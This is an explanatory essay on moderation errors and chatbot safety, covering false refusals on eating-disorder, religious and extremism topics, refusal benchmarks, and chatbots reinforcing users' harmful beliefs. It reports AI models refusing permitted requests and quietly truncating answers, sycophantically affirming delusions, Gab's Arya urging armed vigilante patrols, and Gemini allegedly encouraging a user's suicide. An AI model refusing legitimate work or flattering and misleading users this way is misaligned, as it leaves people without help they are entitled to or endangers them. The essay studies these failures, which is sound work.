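A chatbot that shows a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it takes a few seconds of their time, but other mistakes do more harm. A platform that deletes posts or closes accounts its rules were never meant to cover (over-removal) can lose evidence of a crime or silence someone who is recovering. The chatbot equivalent is a false refusal, in which the model declines a harmless or beneficial request because it resembles a harmful one.

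### Why these subjects produce mistakes

The sentence "They told me my family was dead to me, and I felt free" could be a recruiter's advertisement or a member's sincere testimony. A former member might also write it to show how completely they had once believed, and a journalist or scholar might quote it. A moderator who sees only the sentence has to guess who posted it and why. Moderators face the same problem with an Islamic State flag, a photograph of an emaciated woman or a list of what someone ate in a day.

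The mistakes also affect some people more than others. Most people never post about starving themselves or dying for God, so a filter on those subjects rarely affects them. People in recovery, former members of these groups and researchers use the vocabulary constantly, because it describes what happened to them or what they study.

Recommendation systems can confuse the same things. *The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content*, a review of 13 studies of young people's experiences, mentions users in recovery who complained that Instagram treated dieting and body positivity as one subject. It gave them diet recommendations when they wanted encouragement.

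### Posts about recovery

People who have had an eating disorder may want platforms to remove more. For *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, Shrestha, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 Australian professionals and held focus groups with 18 people who had recovered from an eating disorder or no longer had an active one. Participants mostly wanted stricter moderation. One suggested banning any post in which people give their weight or calorie limits, and another said that trigger warnings and blurred images "don't do anything". Several rejected free speech as a defence of harmful posts.

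They often complained about harmful posts that stayed up. One professional described a very underweight woman whose TikTok account consisted of videos of her checking her body, with commenters begging for diet tips. TikTok took no action against the account because she had never mentioned eating disorders herself.

The researchers in this study argue that blanket bans could censor recovery posts that help people. Participants gave some support to the idea that such posts matter. One had found nobody like themselves in "stories of hope" and concluded that there was no hope. A rule against numbers would also catch a woman's post celebrating the weight she had regained. But the researchers excluded anyone with an active disorder, so the study can't show how people who are currently ill feel when a platform deletes their posts.

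Exempting posts that carry a recovery label would reduce wrongful removals but also protect harmful posts. Griffiths and colleagues examined the top 25 search results for each of ten popular recovery hashtags on TikTok. Half of the 250 posts contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons or images presenting thinness as the ideal. An exemption would have protected all of these, but banning the hashtags would also have removed the other half of the posts.

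The researchers also examined a month of TikTok data from 42 people with diagnosed eating disorders. Those who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders. The correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly, and 0.81 after adjusting for how much TikTok each person watched. About a quarter of the relevant videos had both kinds of hashtag, so a rule based on hashtags would have had to both protect and remove them.

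Among the 42 people studied, there was no clear link between watching recovery videos and symptom severity, but a sample that small can detect only a large effect. A post with one worrying feature may also do more good than harm. The findings are a good reason to judge each post by what it contains, but a weaker reason to remove half of them.

### Deleted evidence of atrocities

Platforms remove videos of killings because extremist movements use them as propaganda, but investigators also use these videos to identify the killers. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on videos of executions posted on social media.

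Human Rights Watch measured part of this loss in its 2020 report *Video Unavailable*. It checked 5,396 pieces of social media content that its reports had cited as evidence since 2007 and found that 619, or 11 per cent, were no longer online. Users may have deleted some of these themselves. But the count leaves out anything removed before the organisation's researchers found it, and software now removes many extremist videos before anyone has watched them.

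The platforms had good reasons to take such videos out of public view, so Human Rights Watch asked for an independent archive where investigators could consult them. A platform can hide a video from the public and still keep a copy for a court, but most of its other mistakes are harder to undo.

### The word "shaheed"

"Shaheed" is an Arabic word that many other languages have borrowed. English speakers usually translate it as "martyr", but people also use it for someone who dies in an accident, a natural disaster or a war, and some Muslim families use it as a name. For years Meta removed any post that applied the word to a person on its list of dangerous individuals. Meta told the Oversight Board, the body it created to review its moderation, that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

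The Oversight Board's *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"*, published in March 2024, explains that Meta assumed the word always expressed praise when used for people it had designated as dangerous. Meta's usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation didn't apply, and the public version of its rules omitted this. A reporter who used the customary word for a dead militant could lose the post and receive a severe "strike", and enough strikes could close the account.

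Meta began to reconsider the rule in 2020, couldn't agree internally on a replacement, and asked the Board for advice in 2023. By then it had acknowledged removing speech, particularly by Arabic speakers, that wasn't meant as praise.

The Board called the rule disproportionate and proposed that Meta treat the word as a violation only if the post also shows a weapon, expresses an intention to carry or use one (or urges others to), or refers to an attack that Meta has listed. Even then, the Board said, reporters and people condemning the violence should be able to use the word. Posts that break another rule would still be violations.

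Meta had suggested six such warning signs instead of three. According to its record of the case, *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, Meta tested the Board's version on real posts from countries where the word is common. The three signs caught the most harmful posts, and Meta agreed to adopt them in July 2024. It had also worried that reviewers working quickly couldn't tell whether a post calling an armed man "shaheed" was discussing him neutrally. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to a small share of posts, and the old rule had removed all of them.

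CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024), a statement by a group that monitors antisemitism online, warned that the change could lead to serious harm online and offline, and urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its remaining rules. The evidence so far is inconclusive. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that the Board's analysts found a 19.5 per cent increase in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. That suggests the old rule had suppressed a lot of widely read speech, although news events could also have made the word more common. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the extra posts praised killers.

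### Russia's ban on Jehovah's Witnesses

The company behind the "shaheed" rule was trying to stop violence, but governments sometimes label nonviolent groups extremist. On 20 April 2017 Russia's Supreme Court declared the national organisation of the Jehovah's Witnesses extremist, banned it along with its 395 local branches and ordered the state to take their property. Russia had already blocked the group's website in 2015.

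Jehovah's Witnesses refuse military service and stay out of politics. But Russia's definition of extremism doesn't require violence, and a group can meet it by proclaiming its religion superior to others, as many religions do. The police began arresting members for meeting to pray and study the Bible. In 2019 a court sentenced one of them, the Danish builder Dennis Christensen, to six years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in June 2022, in *Taganrog LRO and Others v. Russia*, that Russia's ban on the group violated religious freedom, and told Russia to release the prisoners. Russia, which the Council of Europe had expelled that March, went on prosecuting Witnesses.

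Jehovah's Witness congregations shun people they have expelled, and someone could reasonably believe that the group harms some of its members. But Russia's ban did nothing to help those members. A Russian Witness with doubts may be more isolated than before, because talking to an outsider could now send their relatives to prison.

A platform that adopted every government's extremism list would have to treat a video of a Bible reading as extremist material. A chatbot that followed the same lists might refuse to tell a doubting Jehovah's Witness how other people coped with being shunned.

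### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose a chatbot maker runs one on 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 involve real risk. The classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented, but that accuracy would be good for such a difficult judgement.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
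|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| No real risk | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or about 9 per cent. There are 999 harmless conversations for every risky one, so 1 per cent of the harmless ones is far more than 95 per cent of the risky ones. The classifier is still useful, because a flagged conversation is almost 90 times as likely to involve real risk as an average one.

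The average also doesn't show who gets flagged. Suppose 20,000 of the million conversations are about eating disorders, controlling groups or holy war, including the 1,000 risky ones. If all the false flags fall on the 19,000 harmless conversations about those subjects, the classifier wrongly flags more than half of them. The company could truthfully report a false alarm rate of 1 per cent while flagging most of the students, former members and recovering patients who discuss these subjects with its chatbot.

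To make half of its flags correct, the company would have to reduce false alarms to less than one in a thousand. It could also have people review the flags. If reviewers kept 90 per cent of the correct flags and only 5 per cent of the false ones, 855 correct flags and about 500 false ones would remain, so 63 per cent would be right, but the company would miss another 95 people at risk. Reviewers would also need information the classifier didn't have, such as what the person wrote earlier or how they answered a question, because they will make the same mistakes if they react to the same alarming words.

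Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on the response to a flag. With between ten and eleven false flags for each correct one, a response is worthwhile if it helps one person in danger more than it harms ten or eleven others in total. A link to a helpline easily meets that standard because most people can ignore it.

A refusal does much worse, because it leaves 9,990 people without an answer they could safely have had and doesn't necessarily help the other 950, who may have needed somebody to keep talking to them. A ban may also cut someone off from their notes on how a group treated them. If every flag led to a police report, officers would receive more than ten reports about harmless people for every useful one. Even the narrow police referrals that people called for after the Tumbler Ridge shooting would therefore need much stronger evidence than a classifier's flag.

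Most classifiers produce a score, so a company can set different cut-offs for different actions. A moderate score could bring up a helpline link, and a high one could send the conversation to a trained reviewer, who would decide on any more serious action.

### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

Published rates of false refusal range from about 1 per cent to more than 90, depending on the model and the subject.

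*RefusalBench* (2026), which tested models on questions about biological research, reported refusal rates at the high end. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 attempts at benign questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25. The 60 attempts were only 12 questions asked five times each, and makers have particular reasons to be careful about biology, so these rates are a poor guide to refusals of questions about churches or diets. Framing also affected the results. Across a larger set of prompts, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6 per cent in the original version and 86.7 per cent in a reframed one.

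At the low end, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social questions. GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent. GPT-4.1 usually cited the article's length, and without those refusals the two models' rates would have been about equal. People rarely ask models to repeat encyclopedia articles, but the test has the advantage that almost nothing in the material deserves a refusal.

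Mistakes were relatively common on some subjects, including religion. Dai and colleagues combined OpenAI's models with its separate moderation filter to imitate a ChatGPT user's experience. This combination blocked articles about religious traditions, particularly Islam, Muslim Americans and Judaism, more often than most other kinds. The filter on its own mostly flagged text for violence, a category broad enough to include an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

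Models make these mistakes partly because they learn to react to wording. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) traced some of this to the stock apology that opens most refusals in training data. They trained small open-weight models on different versions of the same 256 safety examples. Some versions had an apology followed by the reasons for refusing, and others had only the reasons. They then asked the models questions that only sounded dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

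A version of Llama trained with apologies answered about 40 per cent of the harmless questions. When it was trained on reasons for refusing, without apologies, it answered 60 to 71 per cent, depending on the test. When those reasons specified the danger in each request, it answered 72 to 80 per cent. The share of harmful questions it answered also rose, from 2 per cent to 4 or 5. Kim and Kim suggest that a model trained on apologies learns to associate certain words with saying sorry, whereas explanations teach it what makes a request dangerous.

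Large commercial models go through much more elaborate training, so the same change might do less for them. But the experiment is encouraging. In an earlier comparison of 32 models, the safer ones nearly always refused more harmless requests. Kim and Kim removed many false refusals with a small loss of safety, so at least part of the link between safety and needless refusal comes from how companies train their models.

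### Helping someone to leave

Most tests of false refusal use requests that look harmful but are innocent. But a person leaving a controlling group may really want to break a rule and deceive whoever enforces it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied how models respond when a user wants to break a rule that doesn't deserve obedience.

The researchers used a model to write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule, involving 19 kinds of authority, from governments and landlords to families and faith groups. Some of the rules were fair, for comparison. In the other cases, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unjust, somebody was applying it unfairly, or there was an excellent reason to make an exception. They kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the problem immediately, and left out forgery because a model could fairly refuse to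 help with it.

They gave the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. When the rule was unfair or the exception justified, the models failed to help 75.4 per cent of the time. Many of these requests called for knowledge that other people could use to cause harm, but the models also failed to help with 59.6 per cent of the rest. The models often identified what was wrong with the rule, and more than half of the responses that didn't help discussed whether it should be obeyed.

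Making a model more permissive doesn't solve this. Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent of the requests to get round bad rules, more than any other model, but it also helped with a third of the requests to get round good ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with no more than 11 per cent of the requests to get round bad rules, and giving them time to reason made no difference.

The 75.4 per cent figure overstates how often people would be let down. Pattison and colleagues counted a response as unhelpful if it offered sympathy, alternatives or legal advice but didn't explain how to do what the person had asked. Yet a lawyer's phone number may help someone who asks how to pick a lock more than instructions would. They also designed the requests so that a model could satisfy them only by helping to break the rule.

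Suppose a woman wants to leave a group whose elder keeps the members' passports. She asks a chatbot how to get hers back without him noticing, and how to save money without her husband, a loyal member, finding out. Both requests involve deceiving someone with authority over her, so a model that reacts to the deception might refuse, or advise her to talk honestly with the elder, which could ruin her chance to leave.

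We are inferring that models would fail her as often as they failed the people in the study, because her situation is similar. Her case is easier than many of theirs in one respect. In most countries an adult may leave a religious group whenever she likes, so the chatbot doesn't have to decide whether she is justified in breaking a law. It can help her work out which documents she needs, how to replace a passport that somebody else is holding, where she could sleep and which relatives outside the group she trusts, and none of this help would be dangerous if a malicious user received it.

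Questions about her children are harder to handle. If she plans to take them away from their father without telling him, a court may object, and an abusive parent could tell the chatbot the same story. The chatbot would help her more by referring her to a family lawyer or a domestic violence service than by giving her instructions, even though Pattison and colleagues would have scored the referral as a failure. It should still answer the rest of her questions.

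### Answers that leave things out

A model can also withhold something without refusing. Dai and colleagues found that when asked to repeat a text, newer models often summarised it, removed parts of it, or stopped partway through and offered to continue. GPT-5 sometimes did this openly, for instance by offering to repeat an article without the graphic parts. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead stated that the island was an "inalienable part of China".

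A chatbot is often right to leave something out. If a woman with anorexia asks what starvation does to the heart, a good answer can explain the danger without giving weights or calorie counts that she might treat as targets. This is far better than refusing, provided the chatbot tells her that it has left out the numbers, so that she can ask her doctor for them. The woman who wants to leave her group is worse off if she gets four friendly paragraphs about communication and nothing about her passport, because she may conclude that there was nothing else to know.

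Dai and colleagues left these partial answers out of their refusal rates, partly because detecting them took so much manual work. A company could therefore train a model to give vague answers instead of refusing, which would lower its measured refusal rate without helping users.

Outsiders find it harder to notice a chatbot's needless refusals than deleted posts. Human Rights Watch could count missing evidence because links in its reports had stopped working. Arabic speakers could compare their deleted posts and see which word the posts had in common. When a chatbot refuses, only the person who asked sees it, and they may assume the question was improper or reword it. People who left a group in secret are especially unlikely to publish the conversation.

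Unlike researchers who study platforms, those who study chatbots can ask the same question as often as they like. When Dai and colleagues noticed a sudden increase in refusals about abortion, they made 100 requests for GPT-4.1 to repeat an article on anti-abortion movements, and it refused 75 of them. It had repeated the article in an earlier check, and OpenAI had announced no policy change. The team estimates that weekly checks of three models would cost between $11,000 and $14,000 a year. A university could afford that, but the checks would cover only the questions somebody thought to include.

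Chatbot companies could ask trained reviewers to read a sample of refusals and shortened answers, from users who agree to it, and publish the share that were mistakes. They would need to report the results separately for subjects such as eating disorders and leaving a religion, because mistakes on these subjects would barely affect an average over all conversations.

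## Harmful beliefs formed in private conversation with a chatbot

A company could avoid many false refusals by training its chatbot to go along with whatever users say, but the chatbot might then encourage beliefs that harm them. Platform moderation offers little guidance on this risk. A platform's feed can lead someone to increasingly extreme posts, whereas a chatbot company's own product writes the persuasive messages.

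Sometimes the harmful belief starts with the user. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes the man behind the 2021 Windsor attack, who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He came to believe that his AI "girlfriend" on Replika, a companion service, was an angel guiding his destiny. The chatbot never openly called for terrorism, but it kept affirming what he told it.

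In other cases, the chatbot may supply the belief, without any recruiter or extremist forum. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization*, published in June 2026, covers a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who had used Google's Gemini to plan travel and help with writing. The family alleges that after he switched to voice conversations in 2025, Gemini told him that it was sentient and loved him, and that federal agents were watching him. It allegedly sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck, which never appeared, and later encouraged him to kill himself, which he did. Google said the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models were "not perfect".

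### What a chatbot shares with a controlling group

Chatbots' habit of agreeing with users, which researchers call sycophancy, comes partly from training. Companies reward a model for replies that people like, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after concerns that it validated negative emotions and reinforced harmful beliefs. Dukić and colleagues also cite an analysis of 47,000 conversations, which suggests that ChatGPT is ten times as likely to respond affirmatively as critically. Much of that agreement may not be sycophancy, because most of what people tell a chatbot is presumably true or harmless.

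Other features can strengthen the effect. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may treat a suspicion the user voiced last month as an established fact. It is available at three in the morning, when friends are asleep, and can keep discussing the subject for as long as the user wants, with nobody else there to express doubt.

In high-control groups, new friends praise a recruit, fill their evenings and learn their secrets, while people who might raise doubts drop out of the recruit's life. A companion chatbot can have a similar effect without anyone planning it.

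A high-control group wants recruits to accept its doctrine, whereas a chatbot usually moves towards the user's own views. A chatbot has no leader who wants the user's money or obedience. The company that makes it wants people to keep using the product, but normally has no interest in what they believe. Someone who stops using a chatbot isn't punished by losing their family or home, although they may grieve for the chatbot, as some GPT-4o users did.

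These differences affect the help people need. Someone leaving a cult may need a place to live, while someone giving up a chatbot may mostly need other people to talk to. Relatives may also take longer to notice a problem with a chatbot, because there is no group whose name they can look up.

The comparison works better when a chatbot's owner wants to spread a doctrine. Dukić and colleagues tested ten chatbots, including Arya, which belongs to the far-right social network Gab.

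### How the institute tested ten chatbots

The study, published in July 2026 with a grant from Britain's AI Security Institute, examined how chatbots respond to antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject, the researchers wrote prompts for three phases of radicalisation. In "extremist priming", the user is curious or aggrieved but doesn't yet hold extremist views. In "reinforcement", the user holds them, and in "behavioural escalation", the user wants to act on them.

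Two analysts each held a separate conversation with every chatbot on every subject in every phase, 180 conversations in all. Each conversation had up to ten prompts, and the chatbots gave about 1,800 replies in total. The first two prompts were fixed. After that, the analysts worked from a prepared script but could write their own prompts. They tried to imitate a plausible user, not to break the chatbots' safeguards.

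Both analysts then assigned every reply to one of seven main types, ranging from refutation with detailed guidance, through rebuttal and changing the subject, to agreement without challenge and active encouragement. They also scored each reply's risk from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the reply was neutral or clearly discouraged harm, a 3 that it partly accepted a harmful idea, and a 5 that it endorsed or assisted harm. Replies scoring 4 or 5 counted as high-risk. The analysts settled most disagreements by discussion and averaged their scores in the remaining cases, which numbered fewer than 100.

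The table's last column shows how much the average score changed between the first and tenth replies. A dash marks the two chatbots for which the study shows the change only in a graph.

| Chatbot | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies (of 180) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab's Arya | Fringe assistant | 4.2 | 162 | 0.0 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 | +1.5 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 | +0.8 |
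| Gemini 3 | Assistant | 1.9 | 14 | – |
| Llama, through Meta AI | Assistant | 1.8 | 3 | +0.3 |
| Character.AI | Companion | 1.6 | 5 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Assistant | 1.4 | 2 | +0.5 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Assistant | 1.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Grok 4 | Assistant | 1.3 | 2 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Assistant | 1.1 | 0 | 0.0 |

### Arya and the mainstream chatbots

Arya produced three times as many high-risk replies as the other nine chatbots combined. It often added conspiracy theories that the user hadn't mentioned, and it promoted White Christian nationalism whatever the subject. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that Arya told a user worried about crime by migrants, "Arm your household now," and also suggested a patrol of "trusted White men".

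Dukić and colleagues counted 26 replies in which Arya, Gab's chatbot, encouraged users to prepare for warfare or form vigilante groups. They also write that none of the chatbots encouraged violence and that even Arya argued for legal means, which can be true only in a narrow sense. Apple and Google have offered Arya in their app stores since February 2026, although both banned Gab's social network app in 2017.

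The mainstream chatbots produced 54 high-risk replies out of 1,620, or one in 30. About 55 per cent of their replies actively pushed back, while 20 per cent agreed with the user without any challenge. Active encouragement was rare. (The study's text counts 48 such replies from mainstream chatbots, but its tables add up to 25.)

The most common harm was support for a conspiracy theory, which appeared in 121 of the 216 high-risk replies, but 104 of those came from Arya. The mainstream chatbots' high-risk replies encouraged political action, such as protests, about as often as they supported conspiracy theories. Nine counted as recruitment, and several replies directed men to misogynist online communities and influencers. A private conversation can therefore lead someone to a real group.

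### Companions, warmth and agreement

The companion chatbots had an average risk score of 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the mainstream assistants. About 6 per cent of the companions' replies were high-risk, against 2 per cent for the assistants. These averages fit the idea that a product sold as a friend will be slow to disagree, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because Nomi produced 22 of the companions' 33 high-risk replies. Gemini, an assistant, produced more high-risk replies than Replika and Character.AI combined.

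The researchers also set up the companions as loyal friends who were "judgement-free, edgy, direct" and unafraid of the truth. This is realistic, but it may have caused some of the agreement the study found. A fairer comparison would give the assistants the same personality or test the companions without it.

Warmth itself doesn't seem to be the problem. ChatGPT acknowledged or affirmed the user's feelings in 43 per cent of its replies, nearly the highest rate of any chatbot, and produced no high-risk replies. Nomi acknowledged or affirmed feelings in only 16 per cent. A chatbot can tell someone that losing a job is frightening without accepting that migrants are to blame, so a company wouldn't have to make its chatbot cold to reduce this risk.

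Ending the conversation or changing the subject didn't work especially well either. The analysts gave such replies higher average risk scores than direct challenges. When one user blamed Jews for staying silent about the war in Gaza, Replika thanked the user for a pair of jeans.

### Warning signs that changed little

The mainstream chatbots didn't become noticeably more careful when the user was closer to acting. Their average score was 1.8 in the first phase, 1.6 in the second and 1.7 in the third. They pushed back in a little over half of their replies in every phase, but they included detailed guidance or sources of help less often in the third. A user who is considering action probably needs that guidance more than one who is only curious.

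After a mainstream chatbot had agreed with a user without raising any challenge, it did so again in its next reply 39 per cent of the time, about twice the overall rate.

Claude was the only chatbot that consistently de-escalated. In one example, it recognised where the conversation was heading, steered the user towards constructive action and suggested talking to people they trusted. Its scores were only slightly better than those of Grok and ChatGPT, so the finding depends less on them than on the analysts' reading of whole conversations. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate reached a similar conclusion using different prompts. In its tests, Engadget reported, Claude also stood out for discouraging violence.

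None of the subjects was a cult or a religious movement, so we can't tell how well Claude or any other chatbot would have handled a user devoted to a guru. Training data probably contains many rebuttals of famous antisemitic claims, but few of a small sect's teachings. Chatbots may also tend to avoid questioning a user's faith, which is usually appropriate.

*Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?* compared how Islamic and non-Islamic AI systems answered questions about jihadism and about Islamism, the belief that Islam should guide politics. All of them rejected jihadism, but their answers on Islamism differed. A chatbot could therefore pass a test on violence and still influence a user's religious politics.

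### Do longer conversations make it worse?

Excluding Arya, the average risk score in the institute's study rose from 1.6 at the first reply to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi accounted for roughly a third of that rise. In some conversations, it began by rejecting an extremist idea and ended by adopting it. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes one such conversation, about the harm feminism supposedly does to men, in which Nomi concluded after ten exchanges, "I will no longer defend feminism."

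Dukić and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model generates each reply from the conversation so far, and its early objections may influence its replies less as the conversation gets longer. Alternatively, training to please users may influence the replies more when a user keeps insisting.

The test could also explain some of the rise. The researchers asked the analysts to press chatbots harder, with prompts of their own, when they noticed agreement or inconsistent reasoning, so a chatbot that had started showing these signs would get more difficult prompts later. To find out how much conversation length matters, researchers could give a chatbot the tenth prompt at the start of a new conversation and compare the reply with the one it gave after nine exchanges.

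*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested how 25 models respond to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Clinicians wrote the users' messages for 718 short conversations and set criteria for a good reply. The best model met 88 per cent of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71 per cent. Models were better at avoiding harmful content than at calming a situation down. Even when they fully recognised the crisis, they missed at least one recommended step towards getting help 35 per cent of the time, though they usually offered some route to it. A supplement to the paper includes much longer conversations.

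For the supplement, testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model broke at least one of the testers' rules in 18 conversations. It was sycophantic in a crisis in 15, encouraged emotional dependence and isolation in 10, and reinforced delusions or psychosis in 10. These are close to the harms people fear from a private relationship with a chatbot, and some would be hard to detect in a single reply.

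However, 18 out of 20 isn't an estimate of what happens to ordinary users, because the testers were deliberately trying to make the model fail and concentrated on subjects where building rapport had worked best. Half the conversations were about psychosis. They tested only one model, a small one. They also labelled each conversation as a whole, so nobody can tell when the first failure came.

Rein and colleagues tried to measure when replies to distressed users became unsafe, but the clinicians who rated individual replies agreed barely more often than by chance, and the researchers withdrew the analysis. This low agreement is a reason to be careful with the institute's scores for individual replies too, although its analysts used a different scale and discussed their disagreements. In the main benchmark, models scored lower on conversations with several user messages (68.5 per cent) than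 on single messages (74.2 per cent), but the longer cases may have been harder.

### Spiralism

Some beliefs that people form with a chatbot become public. In 2025 Adele Lopez published an account of people posting mystical writing they had produced with chatbots. Much of it was about spirals, recursion and machine consciousness, and Lopez called the shared outlook "spiralism".

A typical user announced on Reddit that their chatbot had "awakened" and now had a personality of its own. The chatbot then wrote more and more of the user's posts. Some users and their chatbots published manifestos, founded subreddits or campaigned for AI rights. Others shared prompts to bring out similar personalities in other people's chatbots, or wrote texts that the users hoped companies would use to train future models.

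Lopez searched hundreds of accounts by hand, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit, where she recorded 115 cases. She found almost none from before January 2025, then a sharp increase at the start of April. Most had begun with GPT-4o. She guessed that the total was at least 2,000, and possibly tens of thousands.

Her account is good evidence that such a community existed and that its members' chatbots produced strikingly similar material. It is much weaker evidence of how common the problem was and who caused it. She found people through their posts, so she missed anyone who kept such beliefs private, and her estimate of the total isn't based on a sample. She alone decided what counted as a case. She also thought most of the relationships were harmful, mainly because the chatbots reinforced false beliefs, but she based that judgment on what strangers posted.

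She found few transcripts showing how the relationships started, but in those the user had often begun with a prompt designed to "awaken" the chatbot. A chatbot that adopts a mystical personality when asked is going along with a request, which is different from introducing the idea to someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

### A parasite or a chain letter

Lopez compares many of these personalities to parasites because they seem to harm their users and get them to create more such personalities. She doesn't think this has to be deliberate, but she takes seriously the possibility that the personalities have aims of their own.

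A chain letter, which has no intentions, may be a better comparison. One that persuades people to copy it will outlast one that doesn't. Similarly, a prompt that makes a chatbot encourage its user to post will spread further than one that produces a private conversation, even if no person or machine intended it to.

Some people may copy it because they sincerely believe that the chatbot is conscious and needs their help, which makes them misguided rather than infected. Others may enjoy being among the first to discover something. Strangers may have gotten such similar results because the models were trained on text from the internet, which contains a lot of mystical writing about consciousness for them to imitate.

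These explanations are compatible, but the chain letter explanation seems the most useful because it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot can have aims. To see how often the chatbot raised the subject first, researchers would need complete transcripts from a random sample of users. OpenAI could do that study privately, but outsiders can't.

Like some new religious movements, Spiralism has converts, symbols and a sense of mission. But Lopez describes no leader and no punishment for leaving, so Spiralism is probably closer to what Newcombe and colleagues call an online cultic milieu than to a high-control group.

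### The bans on r/accelerate

A few months before Lopez's account appeared, moderators of r/accelerate, a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts, were already dealing with a similar problem. According to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, they had quietly banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. A moderator called chatbots "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" (glazing is slang for flattery) and wrote that such posts had increased that month.

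The bans probably made the forum better for everyone else. They may also have stopped some readers from picking up the beliefs, much as suspending an extremist limits their audience. But the moderators were volunteers judging strangers' mental health from a few posts, and had no obvious way to find out what happened to anyone they banned.

When Reddit closed a hateful forum, its members lost the people who had encouraged them. Banning someone from r/accelerate cut them off from people who mostly disagreed with them, but they still had the chatbot that agreed. They could ask it to explain why the moderators had failed to understand.

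Lopez saw signs of displacement too. Ordinary subreddits soon shut down the mystical posts, but this did little to discourage the posters and often prompted them to start their own subreddits. Reddit could close those as well, but the conversations that produced the posts would continue elsewhere.

### Changing the model for everyone

Unlike Reddit, OpenAI could intervene in those conversations directly by changing the model, but it is hard to tell how much such changes have helped. Lopez noticed much less spiralist activity from August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and thinks the replacement was probably the reason. But OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, and some users had already lost faith after catching their chatbot in an obvious lie. When Lopez tried a few of the awakening prompts on GPT-5, about half still produced the intended sort of personality, so users could still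 steer the newer model into such conversations, though it may have been less likely to start them.

Other evidence about newer models is indirect. ChatGPT-5.1 gave no high-risk replies in the institute's study, but the researchers didn't run the same conversations with GPT-4o, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT-5.1 was an improvement.

Rein and colleagues compared two versions of one model on crisis support. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6 per cent, up from 69.4 for Fable 5. The older version had returned blank replies more often, apparently because of a filter, and each blank scored zero. A company that looked only at the overall score would have missed that the newer version did slightly worse on the 668 conversations both versions answered, with 72.6 per cent against 74.9.

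Differences between current models are a better reason for optimism. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models to test how the models affect people's wellbeing. The best and worst models differed by 38.6 percentage points on avoiding harmful behaviour, but only 15.9 on showing helpful behaviour. If some models already avoid harmful behaviour much better than others, existing methods could improve the weaker ones.

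Providers can do more than reduce the model's general tendency to agree. They could check whether a chatbot has gradually adopted a belief that it rejected an hour earlier. They could have its memory record that a user suspects the neighbours of spying, instead of recording that the neighbours are spies. They could train the chatbot never to claim that it has chosen the user for a mission, which would prevent part of what Gavalas's family describes without stopping anyone from discussing religion or writing fiction.

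A change made for all users can also harm those who had no problem. "Awakening" is an ordinary subject for a Buddhist, and a chatbot that treated it as a symptom would be insulting and useless. Someone who really is being followed needs help, not to be told that nobody is watching. Providers would need to test their chatbots on ordinary religious conversations and true but unusual stories as well as on dangerous conversations.

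Dukić and colleagues want regulators to require such testing over many exchanges, and to make companies review samples of real conversations after release, with privacy protections. These reviews would reveal problems that testers hadn't thought of, but staff or software would have to read exchanges that users believed were private. In Britain, most standalone chatbots still fall outside the Online Safety Act, though the government plans to include them.

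### The Christchurch Call benchmark

A new benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation and the Canadian organisation Digital Public Square should make it easier to compare chatbots on this risk. Windeler and Rice described the plan earlier in 2026 in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* A simulated user holds a conversation with each chatbot, based on scenarios checked by a panel that includes people who help others leave violent extremism. Judges then score the whole conversation.

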